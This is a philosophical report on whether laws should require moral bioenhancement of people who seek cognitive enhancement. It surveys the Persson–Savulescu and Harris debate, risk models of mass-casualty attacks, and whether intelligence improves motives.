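# Should cognitive enhancement of humans be conditioned on altering their motivations?

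## The question and its terms

Philosophers have argued since 2008 about whether people should be free to make themselves more intelligent without also making themselves morally better. Suppose a safe medical treatment greatly raises intelligence. A student who keeps failing organic chemistry might want it, and so might a cancer researcher who has been stuck on the same protein for nine years. The question is whether the law should let them have it only if they also accept a second treatment, which changes what they want and care about so that they become less prone to violence or more concerned for strangers.

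Neither the cognitive treatment nor the motivational one exists yet. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, the philosophers who first pressed the question, feared what a more intelligent humanity might do with its weapons. Their best-known critic, John Harris, thought that holding back cognitive enhancement would lead to deaths and that altering motives directly would reduce people's freedom. Much of the disagreement depends on what the terms mean, so this report defines them first.

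### Two kinds of enhancement

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's ability to learn, reason or solve problems above what it would otherwise have been. The definition covers schooling and coffee as well as drugs, implants and altered genes, and it applies whether or not the person was ill beforehand. Some enhancement is already ordinary, and Douglas (2008) notes in *Moral Enhancement* that some American college students report taking methylphenidate (Ritalin) to do better in exams. Requiring people to alter their motivations would be absurd for coffee, but it is worth considering for augmentation, which means large increases in intelligence by biological means.

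Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation, genetic selection or other biological means to give a person morally better motives. Moral enhancement also includes non-biological means, and is as old as child-rearing. In their encyclopaedia entry *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas classify all such interventions by target, metric and means. The target is the feature to be improved, such as a capacity for empathy or a tendency to lash out. The metric is the sense in which it should improve, such as leading the person to do fewer impermissible things or to deserve more praise. Parents and teachers work on many of the same targets as a drug would, but people disagree about the means.

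### Douglas's definition and the counter-moral emotions

The emphasis on motives goes back to Thomas Douglas. In his account, a person morally enhances herself when she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to make her future motives better overall than they would otherwise be. He defines a motive as a mental or neural state or process that will cause a person to act unless she has opposing motives.

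The word "overall" means that a treatment may make one motive worse and still count as a moral enhancement, if the whole set improves. The word "expectation" means that a pill with good evidence behind it counts even if it fails in a particular patient; otherwise nobody could tell in advance whether a treatment was a moral enhancement. The definition doesn't restrict the means, so a woman who spends a year training herself out of her temper satisfies it as well as one who takes a drug.

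Douglas was careful not to claim that the enhanced person is more virtuous, deserves more praise, or will necessarily behave better. He also tried to avoid taking a position on whether a motive is good because of the acts it leads to, its consequences, the character it belongs to, or something in the motive itself.

That restraint leaves open how to tell whether a change in motives is an improvement. Some moral philosophers prize correct reasoning, while others prize sympathy. The right motive also depends on the person and their role. A judge may do best to follow a certain kind of legal reasoning, while a parent should act from love. Someone already overwhelmed by sympathy would not benefit from more of it.

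Douglas avoided this problem by looking for emotions to weaken rather than strengthen. He called them counter-moral emotions. An emotion is counter-moral if nearly everyone considers it a bad motive, or if it interferes with all the motives that people have proposed as good, whether those are moral feelings, reasoning or some mixture. Weakening it should then count as an improvement whichever moral theory is true.

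Douglas gave two examples, a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. The aversion is a bad motive in itself. It can also bias a person who is trying to weigh competing claims fairly, without that person noticing, and limit his sympathy for a member of the group. Douglas admitted that impulsive aggression from a bystander may be exactly what is needed when one person attacks another in the street. In most cases, though, mild provocation sets it off, and it makes reasoning hard and leaves little room for better feelings. He suspected that many people would have better motives with less of either, but he claimed only that having less of some emotions, in some circumstances, would be a moral enhancement.

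Douglas considered an objection that bears directly on the legislator's rule. The worth of a new motive may depend entirely on the person's reasons for acquiring it. If so, somebody who accepts the moral treatment only to get a sharper mind gains nothing morally, because the reason is selfish. Douglas answered with a story about a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is unexpectedly sickened by his fellow marchers, and comes home hating Jews much less. His motives have improved even though he went for racist reasons. By the same reasoning, a moral treatment taken for selfish reasons could still improve a person's motives.

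### Motives, knowledge and behaviour

*Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) reports that the literature distinguishes cognitive, motivational and behavioural improvement. Suppose a factory owner is letting solvent leak into a river. If he doesn't know that people drink the water downstream, telling him will stop the leak, and the improvement is cognitive. If he knows but doesn't care, he may stop because he comes to care, which is a motivational improvement, or because an inspector fits a valve he cannot open, which is a behavioural one. The river ends up clean in all three cases, but his motives change only when he comes to care.

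Both sides of the debate accept that people can know what is right and still fail to do it. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argues that ethical expertise means being better at knowing the good, which differs from being better at being good, and concedes that people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) emphasize this gap. They write that a good person must want to do right strongly enough to overpower selfish and xenophobic impulses, and that people who already know what is right have no obvious use for more knowledge.

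Motives can be hard to separate from beliefs, as with racial aversion. Harris thought this aversion probably rests on false beliefs about the people concerned, which call for education, and doubted that it is a gut reaction like a fear of spiders. Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, set out to defend the idea that direct means could weaken the emotion. If Harris is right, some of what looks like a defect of motive is ignorance, which a cognitive treatment might reduce.

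Behaviour can also improve without any improvement in motives. The standard illustration is the God Machine, an imagined device that leaves people free until they are about to do something gravely wrong, then changes their intention. It would stop murders without making the would-be murderers any kinder. In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) denied that such interventions, which undermine freedom, are moral enhancements in their sense of the term.

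Real treatments are harder to classify. Doctors have given drugs that reduce sexual desire to convicted sex offenders, and lithium or methylphenidate to some violent or aggressive patients. As Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017) note in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, people dispute whether such drugs are moral enhancers or mere "behavioral control". On Douglas's formula, the answer seems to depend on what happens to the desire. A drug that removes a man's wish to assault children rids him of a bad motive, even if it gives him no new concern for the children. A sedative that leaves the wish intact but makes him too drowsy to act on it reduces offending without improving his motives.

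Earp, Douglas and Savulescu also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that more of a good-sounding capacity makes a better person. Grief counsellors who cannot distance themselves from their clients' pain can wear themselves out and do the job worse. In their view, a better moral agent can feel empathy when the situation calls for it and hold it back otherwise.

### Four meanings of "conditioned on"

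The claim that cognitive enhancement should be conditioned on moral bioenhancement can mean at least four things, which differ considerably in whom they restrict and for how long. To compare them, suppose that the intelligence treatment arrives this year and an effective moral treatment arrives thirty years later.

**Sequencing** means withholding cognitive enhancement from everyone until effective moral bioenhancement exists. Good conduct doesn't shorten the wait, so a kind nurse waits as long as a man with four convictions for assault. If the moral treatment never arrives, nobody is ever enhanced. Harris took Persson and Savulescu to be recommending a demanding form of sequencing, in which cognitive enhancement would stay on hold until moral enhancement was perfected, universally available and mandatory.

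**Bundling**, the legislator's rule, means allowing a person cognitive enhancement only if that person also accepts moral bioenhancement. Once the moral treatment exists, a woman who accepts both can have both in the same week, while her brother, who wants only the cognitive enhancement, can't have it for as long as he refuses the moral treatment. The rule restricts everyone who refuses, however decent they are. Forsberg and Douglas raise a similar question in criminal justice, asking whether a state may make moral bioenhancement a condition of release from prison, and whether consent is valid when the alternative is more prison. Until the moral treatment exists, nobody can meet the condition, so for the first thirty years bundling has the same effect as sequencing.

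**Screening** means giving cognitive enhancement only to people whose motives are already judged good. It requires a test of character but no moral treatment, so it could begin this year. The nurse would be accepted immediately, while the man with the convictions would have to wait until the examiners changed their minds, which may never happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to proposing this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online companion to their book on the dangers of advanced AI. They want to raise the intelligence of a group of researchers, and they expect the problems of trusting such a group to be tractable so long as its members "start out visibly altruistic and charitable". They also want the increase to be slow and the institution around the researchers to be well designed.

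**Parallel pursuit** means researching cognitive and moral enhancement at the same time, with neither made a condition of the other. The nurse and the man with the convictions can both have the intelligence treatment this year, but the policy changes where research money goes. Persson and Savulescu endorsed this in their answer to Harris. They asked why one could not have both, since cognitive enhancement would speed up science and some of that science could go into the search for moral bioenhancement. They said it would hardly be coherent to put cognitive enhancement on hold when it might be necessary for finding the moral kind in time.

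Parallel pursuit may not be a condition at all. It belongs on the list because people shift between it and the stricter proposals without saying so, and the usual vocabulary makes this easy to do. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a literature survey by Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), records the view that moral enhancement should "accompany, or even precede" cognitive enhancement. "Precede" suggests sequencing, but "accompany" could mean either bundling, where the same person takes both treatments, or parallel pursuit, where separate laboratories work on the two during the same period.

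Compulsory moral bioenhancement for the whole population is a separate proposal. It would apply even to people who do not want cognitive enhancement, so it is not a condition of receiving it. Persson and Savulescu defended it in the same 2008 paper in which they warned about cognitive enhancement. The rest of this report uses the four names with these meanings.

### A short history

The modern debate began with two papers in a 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. Douglas argued against the thesis that biomedical enhancement is never morally permissible. He imagined a man called Smith who freely chooses a treatment with no side effects, is under no pressure to take it, and gains no other benefit that depends on his choice. Douglas argued that Smith would probably do nothing wrong by taking it. Persson and Savulescu wrote about humanity at large. They argued that cleverer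 people would speed up science and so put weapons of mass destruction within reach of a larger number of wicked people. They concluded that safe, effective moral enhancement should be compulsory if it is ever developed.

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu treat the later literature as having two main strands, each about a different claim. The first claim is that there is an urgent duty to develop moral bioenhancement, and the second is that people may use it. Neither claim implies the other.

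Harris's reply, published online in December 2010 and in print in 2011, gave the debate its most quoted phrase, the "freedom to fall". He took the phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost* and used it to mean the freedom to choose wrongly, without which he thinks there is no virtue. Persson and Savulescu answered within the year. Their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*, began from the premise that human moral psychology developed in small, close-knit societies with primitive tools and has not kept up with technologies that affect the whole world and the far future. The book also covered a wider range of dangers. As Forsberg and Douglas summarise it, Persson and Savulescu now worried about ordinary moral failings spread across many people, such as those behind climate change, as well as the lone attacker with a virus.

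The literature grew quickly, and by April 2014 Specker and colleagues had found 85 publications to review. They complained that many authors overestimated what science could do and that remarkably few had discussed safety or side effects. They wanted philosophers to stop speculating about the moral improvement of all humanity and write instead about treating particular moral pathologies. Eight years later Kudlek still found virtually no consensus about any aspect of the subject, including what moral enhancement is.

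The question has since come up again in arguments about artificial intelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke declaring that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make powerful AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in 2025. In the companion piece, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they propose that the world stop the race to superintelligence and, among other things, invest in making humans smart enough to solve the problem themselves.

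Persson and Savulescu worried about greater intelligence spreading through a population of billions that was bound to include some murderous people. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a large number of chosen researchers who would work for years or decades to make superintelligence safe. They grant that people may reasonably fear that such a group would seize power. But they do not ask for its members' motives to be altered, because they think people with modestly enhanced intelligence would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else.

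## The argument that smarter people make catastrophe likelier

Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper comes down to five claims. Harris reprinted all five in his reply before attacking them. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or even single people to harm millions, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
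3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want this, a population as large as ours is bound to include some of them, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on the scale needed to prevent this is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Therefore scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of such weapons likelier, and cognitive enhancement adds to this badness until someone finds and applies effective moral enhancement.

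The claims about weapons, wicked people and the present state of moral enhancement are empirical. In principle, one could test them by counting the people who know how to build a weapon, finding out how many would like to use it, and following the laboratory work. The claim about wicked people also includes one moral judgement. Persson and Savulescu mention that shrinking the population or screening everyone's genes would also remove the dangerous few, but they see no morally acceptable way of doing either well enough. The conclusion is evaluative because it calls a higher risk of mass killing bad, though nobody in this debate disputes that judgement. The claim that harming is easier than benefiting is not purely empirical, since it depends partly on how one measures a benefit.

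The conclusion doesn't depend on harming being easier than benefiting. If more people can get terrible weapons and some of them want to use them, misuse becomes more likely, however easy it is to rescue people. But this shows only that progress is worse "in one respect". Before giving advice about cognitive enhancement, one has to know whether the same progress would bring enough protection to make up for the danger. The comparison between harming and benefiting matters for that question, and Harris put most of his effort into it.

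The claim about weapons is more convincing for biology than for nuclear physics. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) models how long a civilization survives once many people can end it. He counts only those who could obtain the weapon and deliver enough of it. Designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, yet by his count only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, can end civilization with them. A virus needs no missiles because it spreads by itself. Persson and Savulescu (2008) pointed out that scientists had already built a polio virus artificially and altered mousepox so that it killed every mouse.

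Cognitive enhancement could add to this danger in two ways. A would-be attacker might take the treatment and become able to do work that was too hard for him before. Or a decent enhanced biologist might publish a method so simple that an unenhanced attacker can follow it. Bundling, the rule that nobody gets the cognitive treatment without the moral one, protects only against the enhanced attacker, because the unenhanced one never asks for treatment.

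### Is harming easier than benefiting?

Persson and Savulescu's first example was the shooting at Virginia Tech in 2007, where Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people within minutes. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". On Christmas Day 2009 a passenger on Flight 253 to Detroit tried to set off a bomb, and Jasper Schuringa, a Dutch film director in a nearby seat, jumped on him and stopped him. The plane was carrying 290 people, nine times as many as Cho killed. Harris also gave examples that require no heroism. Someone who notices a fire in a school can raise the alarm, and a nurse can give polio vaccine on sugar lumps to 32 children in a few minutes. The time it took to develop vaccines doesn't undermine the comparison, because the semi-automatic handgun also took a long time to develop.

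Harris's strongest example was smallpox. By the estimate he quotes, it killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization launched an intensified campaign against it in 1967, and the disease no longer exists in the wild. A permanent preventive measure keeps saving lives every year, and Harris thought it unlikely that such a measure would save fewer lives than the disease had taken.

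Persson and Savulescu didn't deny any of these rescues. They pointed out that most people with a car could kill several pedestrians on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any of them will ever have the chance to save that many. A killer can choose when to act, while a rescuer has to happen to be in a position to stop a threat to a number of people, as Schuringa was on that plane.

Charity looks like an exception, because Persson and Savulescu accept that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by donating to the best aid agencies. They reply that this is possible only because global inequality is huge and other people have already built the agencies. A fair comparison would have to include imaginary "harm agencies" that sold deaths just as cheaply, with no law or security measures to stop them.

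By what Persson and Savulescu call a generous estimate, the campaign against smallpox saved 300 million lives in ten years. They argued that people who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill at least as many much sooner, with less medical knowledge than it took to develop the vaccine. Even a perfect smallpox vaccine would show only that saving people from smallpox is as easy as killing them with it, and an attacker can use something else. Persson and Savulescu suggested Ebola, which at the time had only an experimental vaccine that worked in monkeys if given within thirty minutes of exposure. Regulators approved an effective vaccine against the deadliest kind of Ebola in 2019, the sort of progress Harris was counting on, but an attacker could still choose another virus.

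Persson and Savulescu seem to be right about everyday opportunities. They also have an argument meant to work even if chances to rescue were as common as chances to kill. They compare a life to a house of cards, because a person stays alive only while countless necessary conditions hold, and removing any one of them is enough to kill her. They conclude that killing someone harms her more than saving her would benefit her. The killer takes away her whole future, while the rescuer can't claim credit for all of it, because it depends on so much else.

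This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a benefit, which is making someone better off than she would have been without the act. Suppose a ten-year-old girl will live to eighty unless she drowns in a canal today. A passer-by who pulls her out of the water leaves her seventy years better off than if he had walked on, and a man who pushes her in and lets her drown leaves her seventy years worse off. Her future also depends on many other things going right, but that is true in both cases. The house of cards does show that there are many ways to end a life, and that someone protecting it has to guard against all of them.

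The same problem arises on the largest scale. Persson and Savulescu define Ultimate Harm as an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. They think a superpower could cause it with nuclear weapons, but that nobody could provide an equal benefit, because nobody can ensure that worthwhile life will last forever. Harris objected that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good consequentialist can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu replied that another madman or an asteroid might destroy the world tomorrow. But if the world will end tomorrow anyway, the first madman would destroy only a day. Killing him saves as much of the future as he would have destroyed, however long that future would have been.

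There is still an asymmetry, but it comes from repetition. Defenders have to stop every attempt, because an attacker has to succeed only once. Harris himself wrote that there is "no such thing as *ensuring* safety", and Persson and Savulescu took this as a concession.

### The arithmetic of a large population

Suppose that N people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small probability p of doing so in any given year, regardless of what the others do. The probability that one particular person refrains is 1 − p, so the probability that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

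1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the risk of at least one that year is about 63%. Sotos extends the same formula over many years to show that the median time until the first catastrophe is about 0.7/(N × p). The table applies the formula and this approximation to a moral treatment of varying strength and coverage.

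| What the treatment does | Yearly risk | Median time to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 8 months |
| Halves p in everyone | 39% | 17 months |
| Reduces p to zero in half the people | 39% | 17 months |
| Cuts p a hundredfold in 90% of people | 10% | 6 years |
| Cuts p a hundredfold in everyone | 1% | 69 years |

Halving everyone's willingness to commit mass murder would be an astonishing result for a drug, but in this example it delays catastrophe by only nine months. Even the hundredfold cut leaves a risk of 1% a year, which adds up to about 63% over a century. On these numbers, a moral treatment would have to be extremely strong to keep anyone safe for long.

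The drug also has to reach nearly everyone. If it cuts p a hundredfold but a tenth of people go without it, that tenth accounts for over nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so making the drug stronger would hardly help.

Coverage matters even more if the people who refuse are the dangerous ones. Suppose that almost all of the million are harmless, and that the risk comes from a thousand people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting in a given year. The yearly risk is again 63%. If everyone except those thousand takes the treatment, coverage is 99.9% but the risk doesn't change. Persson and Savulescu expected the people who most need moral enhancement to be the least inclined to take it, which is why they wanted it to be compulsory. But the example also supports a much narrower policy, because anyone who could identify the thousand could remove nearly all the risk by treating them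 or keeping them away from laboratories, and leave the other 999,000 alone.

N, the number of people able to end civilization, can at least be estimated. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) reports a search of a medical research database for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, which found about 180,000 people who had written five or more. Sotos regards them as a pool of people with relevant skills, and says that far fewer engineer organisms today. He calculates that if all of them could end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, the median time to catastrophe would be just under four years. For a group of 3,000, it would be 231 years.

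Sotos suspects that a p of one in a million is too low for people who know how to do it, but he also tries one in a billion, which he calls optimistic. At one in a billion, civilization would have a median lifespan of nearly four thousand years with the same 180,000 people. Nobody has a measurement that would settle which figure is closer. Persson and Savulescu's claim that there are "bound to be" such people is plausible for humanity as a whole, but the argument needs people who are both murderous and capable, and their number depends heavily on p.

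### Shared motives and active defenders

The formula also assumes that people act independently, and they don't. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, argues that behaviour spreads from person to person much as an infection does. If enough people took a moral treatment, those who hadn't would have fewer people to catch bad behaviour from and more to catch good behaviour from. On this view, a voluntary programme could work without treating everyone, as vaccination does.

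Some of Gibson's evidence is only distantly related to mass murder. One of the main studies concerns rudeness at work, which colleagues pass on to others who never met the first rude person. Gibson admits that the necessary coverage is unknown and might be so high that only compulsion would achieve it. Small groups and individuals set on Ultimate Harm would also remain, so the police and counter-terrorism services would still be needed. Contagion weakens the case for universal coverage, but it doesn't help much against a loner who has already decided to cause such harm.

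The formula also overstates the chance of an attack in any given year when attackers share influences. If a single manifesto inspires many attackers at once, the same average number of attacks falls in fewer years, although those years may be worse.

Not knowing p has a similar effect. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the yearly risk for a million people falls from 63% to about 43%, because there is an even chance that none would ever do it. Sotos remarks that spreading p around its average makes survival less likely. This is correct when p differs between individuals, but when they all share one unknown value, spreading it makes survival more likely. Ten peaceful years would also be evidence about p. If a million people really had possessed the means throughout and each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of using them,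 the odds against such a record would be about 22,000 to one.

The biggest omission is defence, since in the simple formula every attempt succeeds. Let q be the probability that an attempt gets past the police, suppliers who refuse orders, vaccines and any other defences. The yearly risk becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^N. Cutting q a hundredfold reduces the risk exactly as much as cutting p a hundredfold, without changing anyone's motivations.

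The inference from smarter people to likelier catastrophe is weakest here, because cognitive enhancement may well raise N but may also lower q. If ten times as many people acquire the means of mass destruction, and each attempt becomes twenty times less likely to succeed, a yearly risk of 63% falls to 39%. Harris in effect argued that q could fall when he said that cognitively enhanced science might produce a vaccine against engineered smallpox in time. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that defences work in ordinary life, where the law and various security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from abusing their power over hundreds of lives.

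There are good reasons to doubt that defence would keep up, however. Sotos points out that if somebody releases a new pathogen and people haven't already been vaccinated, doctors must detect the attack and identify the agent. Scientists must then develop and test a remedy, and manufacturers may have to produce billions of doses, all of which must reach patients before the disease takes hold. A different pathogen may require starting again. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same difficulty for a world where terrorists have advanced AI. Retaliation won't deter a suicide attacker, so society has to defend against each offensive technology, which may be hopeless if some are much easier to weaponize than to defend against. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that an explosion of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe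 for many years, though it adds that governments and others could develop protective technologies first.

Another option is to tightly control dangerous equipment and materials, which would lower N or q without changing anyone's motives. Sotos observes that Stalin could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and that he could not have done it with the same brain in Switzerland. Sotos was writing about superintelligent machines, but the point applies equally to an enhanced murderer. Persson and Savulescu's short list of alternatives to moral enhancement includes population reduction and genetic screening but not such controls.

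### Accidents and the cost of delay

People also cause disasters without meaning to. Harris cited Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, along with the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots. He doubted that moral enhancement would do anything about such disasters. Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence is dangerous, but replied that they had claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary for removing the danger, not that it is sufficient. They added that they had also discussed negligence in 2008.

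This answer is logically fine, but anyone who gives it concedes a lot. Sotos's p includes every reason a person might trigger a catastrophe, from hatred to ineptitude to equipment that doesn't fail safely. If a fifth of p comes from honest mistakes, a perfect moral treatment for all million people in the earlier example would cut the yearly risk from 63% to 18%. It could bring the risk down to 1% only if mistakes made up about a hundredth of the original p. Some negligence is a failure of motive, because a technician who cares about the people downwind is more likely to check the valve twice. But a kind and careful technician can still misread a gauge, and cognitive enhancement seems more likely than moral treatment to prevent that kind of mistake.

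Harris's other objection was that while humanity held back cognitive enhancement, patients would go on dying of diseases that faster science might have cured. He drew on the historian Barrington Moore Jr, who said that anyone counting the victims of a revolution should also count the people the old order kills year after year. Harris found it ironic that Savulescu, who had often attacked delays in medical innovation, now seemed to be recommending one.

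Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which they thought it would be "almost crazy" to enter. They called the gain small because our quality of life is already high. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton replied that this is false for a great many people, such as those living with disease, disability or crop failure. She also argued that refusing enhancement could itself threaten survival, because if climate change has gone too far for present methods, better scientists might be humanity's only chance of reversing it.

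Whether delaying cognitive enhancement would save more lives than it loses depends on how much risk enhancement would add. With about eight billion people alive, one extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so no amount of medical progress could make up for that. An extra thousandth of a percentage point means 80,000 expected deaths a year, which a few good cures could outweigh. Persson and Savulescu can add that Ultimate Harm would also deprive everyone who might have lived later, which makes even a small risk more serious. Fenton's climate example shows that the same reasoning can count against delay if faster science would prevent extinction from another cause.

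Withholding cognitive enhancement until a moral treatment is ready would also delay the moral treatment, which is a problem for anyone who wants moral enhancement urgently. Gordon and Ragonese point out in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that scientists would need major advances to develop a moral treatment, and that cognitive enhancement could help them make those advances.

### Did Persson and Savulescu want a freeze?

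Harris's complaint about delay assumes that Persson and Savulescu wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and parts of the 2008 paper do read that way. Fenton quotes them as writing that the further growth of science, even at its ordinary pace, will be "bad for us", and that biomedical enhancement would make this worse by speeding it up. They also wrote that, because human survival was at stake, there might be reasons not to pursue cognitive enhancement even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms. Fenton noted that they did not call for halting science, but she found it hard not to read their conclusion as advice to slow it down.

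Gordon and Ragonese also think Harris's reading is fair. As they understand the argument, cognitive enhancement carries an unacceptable risk that only moral enhancement can remove. Since Persson and Savulescu admit that moral enhancement is a long way off, the argument seems to imply a long delay for cognitive enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu rejected this reading. They had said that progress was worse in one respect, and that they had not tried to weigh its good respects against its bad ones. They went further in a later paper, which their reply to Harris mentions. There they speculated that technological development became worse all things considered about half a century ago, when it first gave people the means of Ultimate Harm, and that it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They still didn't recommend a freeze, because they saw almost no chance of undoing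 humanity's destructive power and thought that moral enhancement depended on further science.

They therefore recommend pursuing cognitive and moral enhancement in parallel. The 2008 paper gave a reason to worry about cognitive enhancement but didn't say clearly what to do about it, so Harris and Fenton are not solely to blame for supplying their own answer. Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied to Fenton separately in *The turn for ultimate harm*. A later commentary, *The current debate*, judges that reply largely successful, but objects that it never addresses her point that biological moral enhancement needs scientific progress, including cognitive enhancement. In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu accept this point and use it as a reason against a freeze.

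Cognitive enhancement could raise the yearly risk of catastrophe and still lower the total risk, if it brought an effective moral treatment soon enough. Suppose that the risk is 1% a year and that the treatment is thirty years away without cognitive enhancement. The chance of a catastrophe before the treatment arrives is about 26%. If enhancement doubles the yearly risk, the chance is still about 26% when the wait falls to fifteen years, but it drops to 18% when the wait falls to ten and rises to 40% when the wait falls only to twenty-five. Delaying cognitive enhancement until the treatment exists is safer when enhancement would raise the yearly risk by a larger factor than it would shorten the wait.

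Gordon and Ragonese propose improving these odds by offering cognitive enhancement first to scientists working on moral enhancement. That could shorten the wait a good deal while giving very few extra people the ability to cause a catastrophe, provided the scientists don't publish anything that makes it easy for everyone else to cause one.

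## Whether greater intelligence improves motives by itself

If a treatment that raised intelligence also made people kinder and fairer, the law would have no reason to require a second treatment for their motives. Harris thought something close to this, arguing that moral enhancement must "in large part consist of cognitive enhancement", which for him included schooling and argument as well as drugs. On his view, a separate moral treatment is mostly redundant because better thinking has the same effect.

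### Can better reasoning cure bad motives?

Harris's main example was racism. A man might distrust the family next door because he believes that people from their country are dishonest. Once he learns that the belief is false, he no longer has that reason to distrust them, and nobody has had to alter his emotions directly. Harris thought that virulent racism now affected only a minority of the world's population, and saw good reason to believe that education and reasoning could defeat it without biological help.

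Reasoning can also change one attitude without affecting others. An argument against a man's dislike of his neighbours leaves his dislike of burglars intact, whereas a drug that weakened his aversions might weaken both. Harris doubted that anyone would ever develop a treatment selective enough to avoid this.

Telling a bigot the truth is different from making him cleverer, though. A cleverer man will find the truth faster if he looks for it, but he can also think of better excuses for what he already believes. So even if education has done everything Harris credits it with, an intelligence treatment might not do the same.

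Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps against racism, but write that realizing racism is false "is not enough to wash away all xenophobic reactions". They suspect that anti-racism is often a façade over a xenophobia that flares up when resources run short, as they think happened in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Their clearest counterexample is paedophilia, which doesn't seem to rest on a false belief that anyone could correct. Hormonal castration reduces a man's sex drive, and they know of no cognitive treatment that works as well.

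Persson and Savulescu also suggest that people have improved morally very little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has come, despite all the moral education in between. But they quote a figure that counts against this view. The psychologist Steven Pinker calculated that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, rather than 100 million, if they had killed the same proportion of people as the wars of a typical tribal society. That twentyfold difference came about without drugs, though the figure doesn't show that intelligence produced it, since courts, police and trade may have done so. Persson and Savulescu reply that weapons have become so powerful that one outbreak of violence could now be enough to end life on Earth.

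### Weakness of will

Their more general reply is that more knowledge won't help people who already know what is right and don't do it.

But cognitive enhancement might also help people act on what they know. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, describe an experiment on goal neglect. The subjects saw pairs of letters and numbers and had to read the item on the right if it was a letter. When a minus sign appeared, they had to switch to the left. Some people fail to follow such a rule even though they can state it when asked, and this happens more often to people with lower intelligence.

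Some moral failures probably come from cognitive limits rather than bad motives. A woman who means to ring her lonely father every Sunday, but keeps forgetting, might ring him more often if she had a better memory. A better memory would not help her brother, who remembers every week but watches football instead. Cognitive enhancement could therefore cure some weakness of will, which somewhat supports Harris's view.

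If cognitive enhancement cured weakness of will, it would cure it in bad people too. The attacker Persson and Savulescu fear most kills because he wants to, not because he tries to do right and lapses. To kill people with a virus, he would have to stick to a difficult plan for months without getting bored or careless. Anything that helps people carry out their intentions makes him more dangerous.

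### Are the two kinds of enhancement separable?

Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that nobody can aim at cognitive enhancement, properly understood, without also aiming at some moral improvement, and vice versa. If they are right, it makes little sense to forbid one and require the other.

Carter and Gordon classify an enhancement by what it aims at, and they take cognitive enhancement to aim at cognitive flourishing. They think Persson and Savulescu treat this flourishing too narrowly, as having more knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorizes baseball statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make sensible everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but he isn't flourishing cognitively because he lacks wisdom, meaning knowledge of how to live well or a deep understanding of important things. Carter and Gordon argue that wisdom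 is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, partly because nearly everyone who writes about it holds that a wise person can't be wicked.

Persson and Savulescu want people to be properly grateful, angry and forgiving. But gratitude involves judging that somebody has done you a favour, and some philosophers, such as Martha Nussbaum, hold that emotions simply are judgements. A treatment that improved people's gratitude would then have to improve some of their thinking.

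Carter and Gordon don't claim that cognitive enhancement is enough for moral enhancement, a view they call "obviously implausible". That concession leaves intact most of the case for making enhancement conditional on changing people's motivations. Suppose a pill improves memory and reasoning so much that a man with four convictions for assault can teach himself virology. If it makes him no wiser, Carter and Gordon can say that it hasn't fully enhanced him cognitively, but he can still do virology. A legislator has to decide whether he may have the pill, and its effects are the same however "cognitive enhancement" is defined.

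The claim about wisdom and wickedness has a similar problem. Carter and Gordon accept that a person can know how to live well without doing so. A swindler, for example, might know how to live well and go on swindling. He fails to count as wise only if wisdom includes good motives by definition, and in that case someone has to show that a treatment that raises intelligence also produces wisdom.

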